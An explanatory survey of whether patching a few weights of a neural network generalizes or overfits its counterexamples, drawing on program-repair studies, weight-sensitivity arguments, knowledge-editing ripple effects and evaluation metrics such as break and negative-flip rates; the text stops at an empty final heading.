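# Whether repairing a few localized weights of a neural network generalizes or overfits the observed counterexamples

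## Localized weight patches and what it means for one to overfit

A localized patch is a change to a small, chosen set of a trained neural network's weights, intended to correct observed failures. Suppose a network that classifies photographs of traffic signs labels a dozen photographs of stop signs as 60 km/h speed limits. An engineer picks twelve weights that seem responsible, adjusts them until the network labels all twelve photographs as stop signs, and leaves the many thousands of other weights unchanged. The engineer still doesn't know whether the network now labels other stop signs correctly, including those that resemble the twelve, or whether it now mislabels signs it used to get right. Retesting the twelve photographs doesn't answer either question, because the engineer adjusted the weights until those photographs passed.

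*Arachne* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) uses the example of confusing a stop sign with a 60 km/h limit to argue that some errors are dangerous enough to need a targeted correction. The paper's repair method is also called Arachne.

### Networks, weights and repair

A simple neural network for classifying images is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and computes a new list, starting with the image's pixel values. Each unit in a layer computes one entry of the new list. It forms a weighted sum of its inputs, z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b, where the numbers w are the weights, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs z when z is positive and zero otherwise. The last layer produces one score for each class, and the network picks the class with the highest score. The German traffic-sign benchmark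 on which Sohn and colleagues tested Arachne has 43 classes and 51,839 photographs.

In ordinary training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels on the training examples. Even a small network that takes images of 28 by 28 pixels, passes them through a single layer of 100 units and sorts them into ten classes has 79,400 weights, not counting the constants b.

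A counterexample is an input on which the network gives a wrong output or violates a stated requirement. For example, a network might mislabel a photograph, or one that advises pilots might recommend a turn toward nearby traffic when a rule forbids it. An engineer can recognize the second failure from the rule alone, without a labeled answer.

The usual response to counterexamples is to retrain, which adjusts every weight to reduce the loss over a whole dataset. *RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes retraining and repair as complementary: retraining aims at better overall performance when time and data allow, while repair aims at one type of error and tries to preserve the network's other behavior. Retraining is also expensive and its outcome partly random, as *PRUNE* (2025) points out, and it may be impossible when the original data are private or the network came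 from a third party. *PRUNE* also describes attaching an extra patch network to the faulty one. This extends the network's structure, whereas a localized patch keeps the structure and changes some of the weights.

Most methods for localized patches work in two steps. Fault localization ranks weights, neurons or layers by how likely they are to be responsible for the failures. A search procedure or constraint solver then looks for new values for the top-ranked weights. Both steps use a repair set, which contains the failing inputs and usually some that the network already handles correctly, whose results the patch should preserve. A patch may change very few weights; Arachne usually selects fewer than thirty.

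### Overfitting in automated program repair

The concern that a patch might fix only the failures used to create it predates network repair. It arose in automated program repair, where a tool takes a faulty program and a suite of tests, at least one of which fails, and searches for a code change that makes every test pass. Tests specify only part of what a program should do, so a patched program can pass them all and still be wrong on inputs they don't cover. The survey *Program Repair* (2022) attributes the low success rate of such tools mainly to incomplete tests. For years, many evaluations missed the problem because they judged patches with the same tests used to create them.

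Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease*, used one test suite to generate patches and a second, independent suite to evaluate every successful one. They studied 998 faulty versions of six small C programs, which students had submitted as homework in an introductory course. For each program, the instructor had written the first suite from the assignment's specification, and the researchers had produced the second largely by automatic analysis of a correct solution. Of the 778 versions that failed at least one of the instructor's tests, the repair tool GenProg found patches for 60% and another tool, TrpAutoRepair, for 57%. When the tools had the instructor's full suite, the median patch from either one passed all of it and 75% of the independent tests. For programs that had passed most of their tests before the repair, the tools were at least as likely to break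 behavior as to fix it.

One of their cases shows how this happens. A student's function for finding the median of three numbers failed a single test in each suite. This time GenProg worked from the automatically generated tests, many of which contained repeated numbers, such as (0, 0, 1). Its patch passed them all, partly by returning the third number in many cases where the second was smaller than the first. That is right for (8, 2, 6) but wrong for (6, 2, 8) and (8, 6, 2). On the instructor's suite, the patch fixed one test and broke two, so the patched function was worse than the original.

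Evidence from code repair gives only limited support to the idea that small patches overfit less because a few edits leave little room for special cases. GenProg trims unneeded edits from its patches, but Smith and colleagues found no detectable difference in overfitting between trimmed and untrimmed patches. TrpAutoRepair's patches also overfitted, although each was limited to one edit.

*Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair* (Le, Thung and colleagues, 2018) extended the inquiry from guess-and-check tools to tools that derive logical constraints from runs of the program on the tests, then have a solver construct an expression that satisfies them. On the homework programs, 61 of the 81 patches (75%) from the tool Angelix failed at least one held-out test, compared with between 80% and 90% for an older tool, SemFix, and for two variants of Angelix with other solvers. On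 faulty programs from a programming contest, Angelix overfitted in 54% of its patches and the others in 68% to 87%. These results show that a solver's guarantee covers only the constraints it receives. They do not show that constraint-based repair is worse than search, because the percentages count patches with any held-out failure, a harsher measure than the share of tests passed.

Angelix did best on both collections, and it is the one whose solver is set to keep as much of the original expression as possible. Le and colleagues suggest that ignoring that expression may have hurt the two variants. Staying close to the original may therefore help, but more than half of Angelix's patches still overfitted. The studies' results also differ on the value of more tests. Larger suites clearly improved patches from the search-based tools but made little difference to the overfitting rate of the constraint-based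 ones.

Language models that write code patches have the same weakness. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) took patches for real Python projects that had passed tests generated by the same model, and ran the projects' own hidden tests on them. Of the 229 such patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 (21.8%) failed, as did 33.0% of those from GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced both. When Claude revised the patches that had failed its generated tests, 22 more passed them, but 14 of those failed the hidden tests. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes* (2026) describes a crude patch for a failure in copying an empty data series, in which the model added a special case for empty series and left the faulty way of copying in place. *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) treats overfitting as inherent in repair without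 a full specification, which would mean that better tools can reduce it but never rule it out.

### Where the analogy with code weakens

Network repair borrowed terms such as "fault", "localization" and "patch" from program repair. Of these, "fault" fits least well. A programmer wrote the faulty line in a program and could usually state the intention it violates, but nobody wrote the weight that an engineer suspects in a network. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, an earlier version of the Arachne paper, observe that humans commit faults in code, whereas misbehavior in networks emerges from training and developers anticipate it. They leave open whether a misbehaving network can be said to contain a fault at all, and explain that they use the word "for the sake of convenience".

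*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) catalogs mistakes people make when building networks, such as choosing the wrong type of model, too few or too many layers, or a layer unsuited to its input. These are design errors, and Sohn and colleagues do not expect changing the weights to fix a network whose architecture is wrong. However, *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes that no trained network can guarantee perfect classification, so a failure does not necessarily imply a bug. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) makes the same point about training programs. The failures on the twelve stop signs could come from a programming error, a shortage of similar photographs, or the residual error that any classifier has.

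*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) distinguishes repairing a network from editing it. A repair aims to recover the behavior of a working network after some corruption has damaged it, while an edit aims to produce a new behavior on a given set of inputs and keep the old behavior everywhere else. By that standard, most localized patches are edits. There was never a correct version of the traffic-sign network to restore, so the engineer has no original to check the result against.

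Networks are closer to code in two exceptional cases. In the first, researchers plant a fault by corrupting chosen weights, so they know exactly where it is. Sohn and colleagues tested their localization step this way, adding random noise to one weight until the network's behavior changed on at least 0.1% of the test inputs. In the second, more recent case, a language model writes network weights directly from a specification, as in the experiments of Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, so a wrong weight has something like an author. Neither case covers an ordinary trained network that fails on some of its inputs.

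### Two ways to overfit

The rest of the borrowed vocabulary carries over better. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) divides all possible inputs into those the program gets wrong and those it gets right. A perfect patch corrects the program's behavior on every input in the first group and preserves it on every input in the second. A patch can fall short through incomplete fixing, when the program still gets some of the first group wrong, through regression, when it starts getting some of the second group wrong, or through both.

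Their toy program shows the difference. A function should add one to whole numbers from 1 to 7 and subtract one from all others, but a mistake in its condition gives wrong results for 5, 6 and 7. If the tests cover only the inputs 0, 1, 6 and 8, a repair tool may produce the condition "greater than 0 and less than 7", which passes all four tests but still gives the wrong result for 7. If the tests cover 0, 1, 7 and 10, the tool may produce "greater than 0 and less than 10", which fixes 5, 6 and 7 but breaks 8 and 9.

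These definitions are too strict for networks. Hardly anyone expects a patch for stop signs to correct every error the network makes, so the engineer has to choose which failures belong together: all mislabeled stop signs, only those labeled as 60 km/h limits, or only those photographed at dusk. In code, the bug itself largely determines this class. A wider class is harder to repair. Under a strict definition of regression, a patch would also fail if it caused an error on just one photograph in ten thousand. Both failings are therefore matters of degree. A patch overfits if it corrects the repair set but not similar unseen failures, or if it corrects the repair set by breaking other behavior. Researchers test for incomplete fixing with a generalization set, made up of similar failing inputs withheld from the repair. A patch's drawdown is the accuracy lost on inputs it was not meant to change.

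Detecting regressions and detecting incomplete fixing require different evidence. Yu and colleagues tried to reduce overfitting with extra tests, which a tool generated by recording what the unpatched program did. These tests reduced regressions for 16 of the 19 bugs where they arose, but did very little for incomplete fixing, because the recorded behavior on the faulty inputs is the bug itself. Similarly, the traffic-sign network's old outputs on many unlabeled photographs can show where the patch has changed the network's outputs. Checking whether the network now classifies unseen stop signs correctly requires collecting and labeling more of them.

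### Local and distributed faults

Whether a patch can generalize depends partly on what caused the failures. A fault is local if correcting a small set of weights would remove the whole class of failures and leave the rest of the network's behavior unchanged. The clearest case is a single corrupted weight in a network that otherwise works. A fault is distributed if it lies in many weights jointly and no small set accounts for it. If the training data contained few stop signs photographed at dusk, that shortage influenced every weight that training adjusted, and there is no particular reason to expect its effects to be concentrated in twelve of them. The face photographs that Sohn and colleagues used to train a gender classifier pose a similar difficulty, with about ten male faces for every three female ones.

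Success on the repair set is poor evidence for telling these apart. In the last layer, the score for "stop" is a weighted sum of the outputs of the units before it. Changing twelve of those weights by amounts d₁ to d₁₂ raises the score on photograph i by d₁a₁(i) + … + d₁₂a₁₂(i), where aₖ(i) is the output of unit k on that photograph. If the score must rise by a certain amount on each of the twelve photographs for "stop" to win, the engineer has twelve linear equations in twelve unknowns. These have a solution whenever the twelve-by-twelve matrix of unit outputs is invertible, whether or not the chosen weights had anything to do with the errors. An engineer who picked the weights at random could therefore also correct the labels on all twelve photographs.

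## Why changing a few weights also changes other outputs

A network applies the same weights to every input, so an engineer who adjusts twelve of them to change the labels it gives twelve photographs also changes the calculation for every other photograph. Some outputs barely change, while others change a lot, mainly because some are much more sensitive than others to those weights.

### The first-order rule

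Let f(x′) be one of the network's scores on an input x′, such as its score for "stop". The derivative ∂f(x′)/∂wᵢ is the rate at which this score rises as the weight wᵢ increases while the other weights stay the same. If a patch changes the chosen weights by Δw₁, …, Δwₖ, the score changes by approximately

Δf(x′) ≈ (∂f(x′)/∂w₁)·Δw₁ + … + (∂f(x′)/∂wₖ)·Δwₖ.

This first-order rule treats the score as linear in the weights near their current values. Where the function is smooth, the rule's error grows roughly with the square of the size of the weight change. The weight changes Δwᵢ are the same for every input, so only the derivatives vary from one input to another.

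Changing a last-layer weight by Δw shifts the score by exactly Δw times the activation it multiplies, which is the output of a unit in the previous layer. For a small change to a weight in an earlier layer, the shift is approximately Δw times the activation times the sensitivity of the score to the receiving unit's summed input. If the receiving unit is a ReLU that is off for a given input, that sensitivity is zero, and a small enough change to the weight does not affect the score for that input.

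*NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) illustrates a last-layer patch on a tiny network with two classes. The network misclassifies the input (0.6, 1) because class 0 leads class 1 by 0.29. Raising one weight from 1.5 to 1.6 adds 0.33 to the score for class 1, which corrects the label. The same change adds 0.40 on (1, 1), but class 0 correctly leads there by 2 and still wins. On (−1, 1), the unit that feeds this weight is off, so the scores stay the same. Whether a patch changes a label therefore depends on how much it shifts the scores and on the margin, which is the winning class's lead over the next-highest class.

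Many patches come from gradient descent, which moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, derive what one such step on an input x does to another input x′. Each weight moves by −η·(∂L/∂f)·(∂f(x)/∂wᵢ), where L is the loss on x and η is the step size. Substituting these amounts into the first-order rule gives

Δf(x′) ≈ −η·(∂L/∂f)·Σᵢ (∂f(x)/∂wᵢ)·(∂f(x′)/∂wᵢ).

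The sum measures how much the gradients of the two inputs overlap, where an input's gradient is the full list of its derivatives. The sum includes every weight in ordinary training, but only the chosen weights in a localized patch. Patching one layer may therefore change the network's outputs for two stop signs together, while patching another layer may change one output with little effect on the other.

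Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, studies how a training update on one input, x, changes a classifier's output for another input, x′. For classifiers that convert scores into probabilities, he splits this effect into three factors: the error on x, the overlap between the two inputs, and a normalizing term for x′. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same formula to the first token (a word or word fragment) that a language model generates, with an approximation error of order η², where η is the learning rate.

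### A worked example

Suppose a network chooses class A when w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ is positive and class B otherwise, where h₁ and h₂ are the activations of two units. The weights are (1, −1). An input of class A with activations (1, 1.2) scores −0.2, so the network mislabels it. An engineer raises w₁ from 1 to 1.3, and the score becomes +0.1. The patch has the following effects on this input and three others:

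| Activations | True class | Score before | Score after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.2) | A | −0.20 | +0.10 | fixed |
| (0.9, 1.15) | A | −0.25 | +0.02 | fixed |
| (0.2, 0.3) | A | −0.10 | −0.04 | still wrong |
| (2, 2.3) | B | −0.30 | +0.30 | broken |

The patch raises every score by 0.3·h₁. The second input was further from being correct than the third, but the patch generalizes to it and fixes it because its first activation is larger. The fourth input, which belongs to class B, has the largest first activation, so the same change raises its score the most and damages its output.

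A smaller increase in w₁ would not help. The class B input's score crosses zero once w₁ has risen by 0.15, but correcting the original failure takes a rise of more than 0.2. Correcting the third input would take a rise of more than 0.5, which would also further raise the score of every other input with a positive h₁.

### Small changes in weights and large changes in outputs

Some repair methods look for the smallest weight change that corrects the failures, hoping to leave the network's other behavior unchanged. In *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization*, Majd, Zhou and colleagues (2021) use a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and two outputs to show that the other behavior can still change. Their printed numbers appear to contain two errors, but the example works if one transposes the second weight matrix and reads the second test point as (100, 2) instead of (100,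 20).

The network misclassifies the input (9, 0), scoring the second class 0.2 above the first. Raising a single first-layer weight from 0.01 to 0.02 corrects this error, putting the first class ahead by 0.01. The original network classifies the input (100, 2) correctly, with the second class ahead by 1.63, but the same weight change makes it wrong by putting the first class ahead by 1.37.

The weight multiplies the input's first coordinate, and each unit of hidden activation adds 3 to the first class's lead. At (100, 2), the lead therefore shifts by 0.01 × 100 × 3 = 3, exactly as the first-order rule predicts. The rule fails at (9, 0) because the hidden unit's weighted sum is −0.02 before the patch, so the ReLU is off, the derivative is zero and the rule predicts no change. But the patch raises the sum to 0.07, which switches the unit on and adds 0.21 to the lead. The rule can miss effects,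 including the intended one, whenever a patch switches units on or off.

To address this, Majd and colleagues also minimize the original loss on a sample of the training data, so the solver directly accounts for the effect on other inputs. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, also argue that restricting a patch to a few weights or one layer does not limit the change in the function. They instead add a small patch network that acts almost only within one linear region, a set of inputs that activate the same ReLU units.

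The distance between two networks' weights limits the average difference between their outputs, but only loosely. *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization* (2021) proves that this difference is at most L times the distance between the weights, where L bounds how fast any output can change with the weights. In the example of Majd and colleagues, the lead changes at a rate of 300 per unit of weight at (100, 2), so even a tiny patch could have a large effect. Networks with distant weights can also compute the same function. For example, swapping the hidden units of a layer, along with their connections, moves the weights a long way but leaves every output the same.

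Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, tested whether versions of an image classifier with more distant weights also differ more in their outputs. They saved a network's weights throughout training and compared the distance between versions with the difference in their outputs on the same images. They found no consistent positive correlation, and between successive passes through the training data, the two measures were negatively correlated for most of training. Ordinary training changes all the weights, so the exact pattern may not hold for patches that change only a few, but the result undermines using weight distance to estimate how much a network's behavior has changed.

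Benjamin and colleagues also found that a few hundred inputs were generally enough to estimate the difference in outputs to within a few percent. An engineer can therefore measure a patch's average effect with little computation, but that average can miss a large change on photographs of a rare kind of sign.

A weight's size is also a poor guide to its influence. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) examines "super weights", single weights that some language models depend on heavily. Setting them to zero severely damaged the OLMo models, but removing the largest weights from Qwen2.5-1.5B was harmless, even though they were larger than those in OLMo-1B (1.20 against 0.83). The paper attributes the difference to unusually large activations in particular model families, which fits the first-order rule that a weight's influence depends on the activation it multiplies.

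### Why a few weights can fit a few failures

The counting argument for twelve weights and twelve photographs also applies when a patch may change k last-layer weights and the engineer wants particular score changes on n inputs. If no input's list of activations at the chosen units is a weighted sum of the others' lists, then for any score changes the engineer requests, some patch produces them, even if the requested labels are nonsense. This condition can hold only if n is at most k. In experiments cited by He and Su, networks trained in the usual way fitted random labels perfectly.

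Correcting labels is easier still, because a score only has to pass a threshold. If correcting every failure requires raising the same score, changing one number may be enough, however many failures there are. The constant b in the score for "stop" acts like a weight whose activation is always 1. Raising it far enough corrects every misread stop sign, but also makes the network label every other sign as a stop sign.

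Including correct inputs in the repair set prevents unwanted changes to other outputs by adding constraints that preserve those inputs' labels. In NNrepair, Usman and colleagues use a solver to choose an adjustment δ for each suspect weight, subject to these constraints and the ones that correct the failing inputs. In a last-layer repair of the 43-class traffic-sign network, preserving one photograph's label takes 42 inequalities, one for each rival class.

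No solution exists if the constraints conflict. If two inputs produce identical activations at the chosen units, changing those units' last-layer weights shifts both scores by the same amount, so no patch to those weights can raise one score and lower the other. If the chosen units are all off for a failing photograph, changing their outgoing weights cannot correct it. With more inputs than weights, the engineer generally cannot produce an arbitrary set of score changes, but may still be able to move each score to the required side of its threshold.

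The two-feature example has such a conflict. Correcting (1, 1.2) by changing w₁ alone requires w₁ to be above 1.2, but keeping (2, 2.3) in class B requires it to be below 1.15. Changing w₂ alone also fails. Changing both to (−5.9, 5) works, because it gives the failing input a score of +0.1 and leaves the class B input's score at −0.3. The new weights also correct the other two class A inputs in the table, so all four inputs now pass.

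The engineer's patch protects one correct input by reversing the rule that the network used for the rest. An input with activations (1, 0.5), which belongs to class A and used to score +0.5, now scores −3.4. Choosing different values would not help, because every pair of weights that satisfies both constraints has a negative w₁ and a positive w₂ and gives (1, 0.5) a negative score.

The change is so large because the two constrained inputs have activations in nearly the same proportions. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, prove a general bound for changes to one layer. To shift the layer's output by r on an input with activations h, while leaving a second input's output unchanged, the size of the weight change must be at least

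r / (‖h‖·√(1 − d²)),

where ‖h‖ is the length of the list h and d is the cosine of the angle between the two inputs' activations. As d approaches 1, the bound grows without limit. In the example d is about 0.9998 and the bound is 9.1, which the patch to (−5.9, 5) just meets. Changing w₁ alone took only 0.3. A solver can thus satisfy a few extra constraints and still leave the network worse off on the inputs that nobody listed.

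### How far updates reach in practice

He and Su measured how much updating a network on one input changes its predictions on others. They called a network locally elastic if the change is large for similar inputs and shrinks gradually with distance. Their measure divides the change in prediction on another input, x′, by the change on x, the input used for the update. On two artificial datasets, the correlation between this ratio and the distance between the inputs was −0.97 and −0.92 for ReLU networks, but only −0.48 and −0.14 for linear networks of the same size.

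The paper explains the difference with a simplified network that has one hidden layer and random weights. In that network, the ratio depends partly on how many ReLU units are active for both inputs. Dissimilar inputs tend to share fewer active units, so an update on one changes the output for the other less. This gives some reason to expect that a patch for one stop sign will help with similar stop signs and have little effect on unrelated images.

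The pattern was weaker on real images. He and Su tried to separate pairs of classes, such as cats and birds, using only how much an update on one image changed the prediction for another. On handwritten 5s and 8s, one version reached 75.9% accuracy, compared with 50.4% for a standard clustering method. On color photographs from the CIFAR-10 benchmark, none of their versions exceeded 63%, compared with about 50% for guessing. In a later study, *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets* (2021), the stronger effect on related inputs appeared early in training, well before accuracy leveled off.

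Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, studied whether a small gradient step on one input raises or lowers the loss on another, and how far this effect extends. Two inputs have positive stiffness if a step that reduces the loss on one also reduces it on the other, which happens when their loss gradients have a positive dot product. In image classifiers, stiffness was high between images of the same class for most of training. It was also above average between related classes, although the network was given no information about which classes were related.

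Once a network began to overfit its training data, stiffness fell toward zero even within a class, so an improvement on one image no longer consistently helped others. The distance over which an update affected other images also shrank as training went on. If patches behave like these small updates, a patch made from the same dozen stop signs could generalize in one network but not in another that has trained for longer. Fort and colleagues did not test patches, which usually change fewer weights by larger amounts.

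More recent measurements come mostly from language models, where researchers change a stored fact and check what else changes. In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that gradient overlap predicted which related facts would update along with the edited one, with correlations of up to 0.85. The overlap did not track logical relations between statements. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". However, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between overlap and change for facts that should have stayed the same.

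In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) applied five editing methods to three language models and measured how much the models' answers about unedited facts shifted. The overlap between the gradients of the edited and unedited facts had a rank correlation of 0.31 to 0.69 with the size of the shift. A simpler measure, the similarity of the two facts' activations at one intermediate layer, had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.92. A plausible reason is that these edits change only a few layers, whereas the full gradient includes many weights that the edits never touch. The high correlations may partly reflect the choice of test pairs, which the researchers selected to cover a wide range of shifts under one of the methods.

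Huang and colleagues tested five editing methods on the language model GPT-J. The edits correctly changed an average of 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed, but they also corrupted 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. Corruption was more common among facts whose activations were close to the edited fact's. The method that correctly changed the most related facts (68.2%) also corrupted the fewest of the facts that should have stayed the same (54.5%), so the choice of weight change can improve both rates.

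*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) reports that teaching a language model one new fact can make it misapply that fact in unrelated contexts. The probability the model gave the fact's key words before training predicted how strongly this would happen. Two changes to the training procedure cut the effect by 50% to 95% without preventing the model from learning the fact.

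In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods for making a language model forget hazardous biological knowledge, using 352,961 questions on topics ranging from very close to the target to almost unrelated. Like localized repairs, these methods can change outputs they were not meant to change, though they are generally not localized themselves. All eight reduced accuracy most near the target topic, and for nearly all of them accuracy recovered with distance from it. Two caused steep losses at every distance. The accuracy curves were nearly identical across four model families, which suggests that how far the losses spread depended more on the method than on the model.

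The effect was uneven even among questions about hazardous biology. Accuracy fell much further on the original benchmark's questions than on new questions that covered the same topics in different words. An evaluator who checked only the original questions would have greatly overestimated how much the model had forgotten.

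## Which inputs to hold back and what to count

An engineer can't test a patch on the same failures used to make it, so the test inputs have to be set aside before the repair. The engineer first decides which failures the patch should correct, such as stop signs labeled as 60 km/h limits, and then divides the available inputs into six sets. None of these inputs should come from the network's training data, because the network is usually more accurate on that data than on new inputs.

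| Set | Contents | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Repair set | Failures to correct and correct inputs to protect | Whether the method can fit what it was given |
| Validation set | More inputs of both kinds | Which of several candidate patches to keep |
| Generalization set | Unseen failures of the same type | Incomplete fixing |
| Variations | Repaired photographs, slightly shifted, darkened or blurred | Whether the patch depends on exact pixels |
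| Unrelated failures | The network's other errors | Whether the patch acts only on its target |
| Correct inputs | A random sample of inputs the network gets right | Regressions |

The engineer makes patches from the repair set, picks one with the validation set, and only then looks at the results on the other four sets.

Variations need a separate count because they are an easier test than new failures. A patch fitted to a photograph of a stop sign may correct a darkened copy of that photograph and still fail on a different stop sign. Ishimoto and colleagues similarly distinguish evaluations of edited facts in language models, which test paraphrases of the edited prompt, from evaluations of network repair, which test new inputs with the same type of error.

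The sample of correct inputs should be random, not limited to those the network was least sure about. Inputs with small margins are easier to break, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, however, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for signs that an update would break a correct answer, using six pairs of older and newer language models. The old model's low confidence did not fully explain which answers went wrong, and the best predictor varied with the task and model pair. An engineer can add low-margin inputs to the test but should count them separately.

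### How leakage flatters a patch

Leakage occurs when inputs used to make or choose a patch also count toward its test result. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) found that some earlier evaluations had used part of the test set for the repair, or had chosen among repaired networks by their test results. Its own comparison of 16 methods used four separate sets, which for the CIFAR-10 photographs were 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for validation, 5,000 for repair and 5,000 for the final test.

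The simplest leak is to include the failures used for repair in the evaluation. In one experiment, Sohn and colleagues gave Arachne a random tenth of a clothing classifier's failures. The patches corrected 8.7% of the failures used for repair and 4.2% of all failures, or about 3.7% once that tenth is excluded. The correctly classified inputs also came from the whole test set, so the break rate covers inputs that the search was already meant to protect. For their main test of generalization, Sohn and colleagues used one half of the test set for repair and the other for evaluation.

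Choosing the patch that scores best on the test failures also leaks information from them, though less obviously. Suppose an engineer makes 20 patches, each of which would correct 60% of similar failures in the long run, and tests them all on the same 100 failures. If their results vary independently, the best patch will correct about 69 on average. The extra nine are due to luck, so on 100 new failures the same patch would correct about 60 on average. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its attempts to repair small networks by retraining. It reports that one success came from about 30 exploratory runs and that this success does not establish a reliable repair.

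The networks in that work handled only short sequences of symbols, so it was also possible to check every legal input. One retraining recipe for a sorting task corrected, in every run, all five sequences of a single symbol repeated six times, but the total number of failures over the 19,530 legal inputs rose. The recipe would have scored perfectly on a test limited to the targeted failures.

Near-duplicates also leak information from the repair set into the generalization set. If a car's camera took ten photographs of one stop sign in a second, and five go into each set, the five in the generalization set are variations of the five used for repair. The engineer should assign all ten to the same set.

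### Measures and their denominators

Suppose a network gets 1,000 of 10,000 test inputs wrong. An engineer uses 50 of these failures to make a patch, which corrects 45 of them. The patch also corrects 60 of 100 unseen failures of the same type and 10 of the remaining 850 failures. However, it breaks 90 of the 9,000 inputs the network originally got right, none of which were used to make the patch. In the formulas below, A(S) is the accuracy on a set S before the patch and A′(S) is the accuracy after it.

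| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Repair rate on seen failures | corrected seen failures / all seen failures | 45/50 = 90% |
| Repair rate on unseen failures | corrected unseen failures of the type / all unseen failures of the type | 60/100 = 60% |
| Ratio of the two | unseen repair rate / seen repair rate | 0.67 |
| Break rate | broken inputs / formerly correct inputs | 90/9,000 = 1.0% |
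| Negative flip rate | broken inputs / all test inputs | 90/10,000 = 0.9% |
| Generalization | A′(G) − A(G), on generalization set G | 60% − 0% = 60 points |
| Drawdown | A(D) − A′(D), on drawdown set D | 100% − 99% = 1 point |
| Per-class change | A′(K) − A(K), on all inputs K whose true label is one class | needs a count for each class |

The patch repaired only 1.2% of the unrelated failures (10 of 850), compared with 60% for its target.

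Papers use the same names for rates with different denominators. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines a negative flip as an input that the network got right before an update and wrong after it, and divides the number of flips by the number of all inputs. Sheng and Lu divide by the number of inputs the network got right before the update, so their negative flip rate is the break rate in the table. Their rate is about 1.1 times the other if the network was 90% accurate before the update, and twice the other if it was 50% accurate.

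Repair rates have the same problem. The repair-rate formula in You and colleagues' paper divides by all test inputs, so a network with 97.9% accuracy could never score above 2.1%. Yet they report more than 70% for one method on such a network, so they evidently divided by the number of failures.

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) measures generalization and drawdown as differences in accuracy. In one task, the generalization set contained 10,000 images of handwritten digits with artificial fog added, and the drawdown set contained the same digits without fog. The network already classified 19.5% of the foggy digits correctly, so a gain on that set reflects the failures a patch corrects minus the successes it breaks. In the example above, the drawdown set holds only formerly correct inputs, so drawdown equals the break rate. Adding the 850 unrelated failures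 would reduce drawdown from 1.0 to 0.8 points, because the ten that the patch corrects would offset some of the damage.

The ratio of unseen to seen repair rates measures how much of the repair rate is lost between seen and unseen failures, but not how much the patch repairs. A patch that corrects 5% of each kind scores a perfect 1. The ratio is also unstable when the seen repair rate is low and undefined when that rate is zero. For ten common types of traffic-sign error, Sohn and colleagues obtained an average ratio of 1.37 with a standard deviation of 1.63, after leaving out two types for which the ratio was undefined. Their table also includes negative repair rates, which are impossible under their formula. They appear to have counted the net decrease in errors of each type, which is negative when a patch creates more such errors than it corrects.

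### When accuracy rises and the network gets worse

The patch in the example corrects 45 + 60 + 10 = 115 inputs and breaks 90, so the network gets 25 more right and its accuracy rises from 90.00% to 90.25%. But 45 of the corrections are among the 50 failures that the engineer used to make the patch. On the other 9,950 inputs, the patch corrects 70 and breaks 90, so the network gets 20 more wrong and its accuracy falls from 90.45% to 90.25%.

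The loss of 20 is uncertain because it is the difference between two counts that would both vary in another sample. Its 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(70 + 90), or 25 inputs either way. The test gives no evidence that the patch improves overall accuracy on new inputs, but it doesn't firmly establish a decline. The engineer may still want the patch if confusing a stop sign with a speed limit is much more dangerous than the errors the patch introduces.

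That decision requires both counts, because very different patches can have the same net effect. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, express the loss of accuracy from an update as the negative flip rate minus the positive flip rate, which is the share of all inputs that the update corrects. In their example, two updates change accuracy by the same amount, but one breaks one input in ten and the other breaks three in ten. In their experiments, updates caused detectors to miss up to 3% to 6% of the malware they had previously caught, which could happen even when average performance improved.

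The 90 broken inputs can be compared with the number that ordinary retraining would break. Yan and colleagues compared two ImageNet classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both had 78.3% accuracy, but they differed on 10.4% of the images, so replacing one with the other would break about 5.2% of all images and correct as many. To compare networks with different error rates, they divide the negative flip rate by (1 − e)·e′, the rate expected if the two networks made their errors independently, where e and e′ are the old and new error rates. The result was about 30% for two training runs of a smaller ImageNet classifier, compared with about 10% for the patch in the example. By this measure, the patch disturbs the network less than retraining would, as one would expect from a change to a few weights.

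### How far to trust a repair rate

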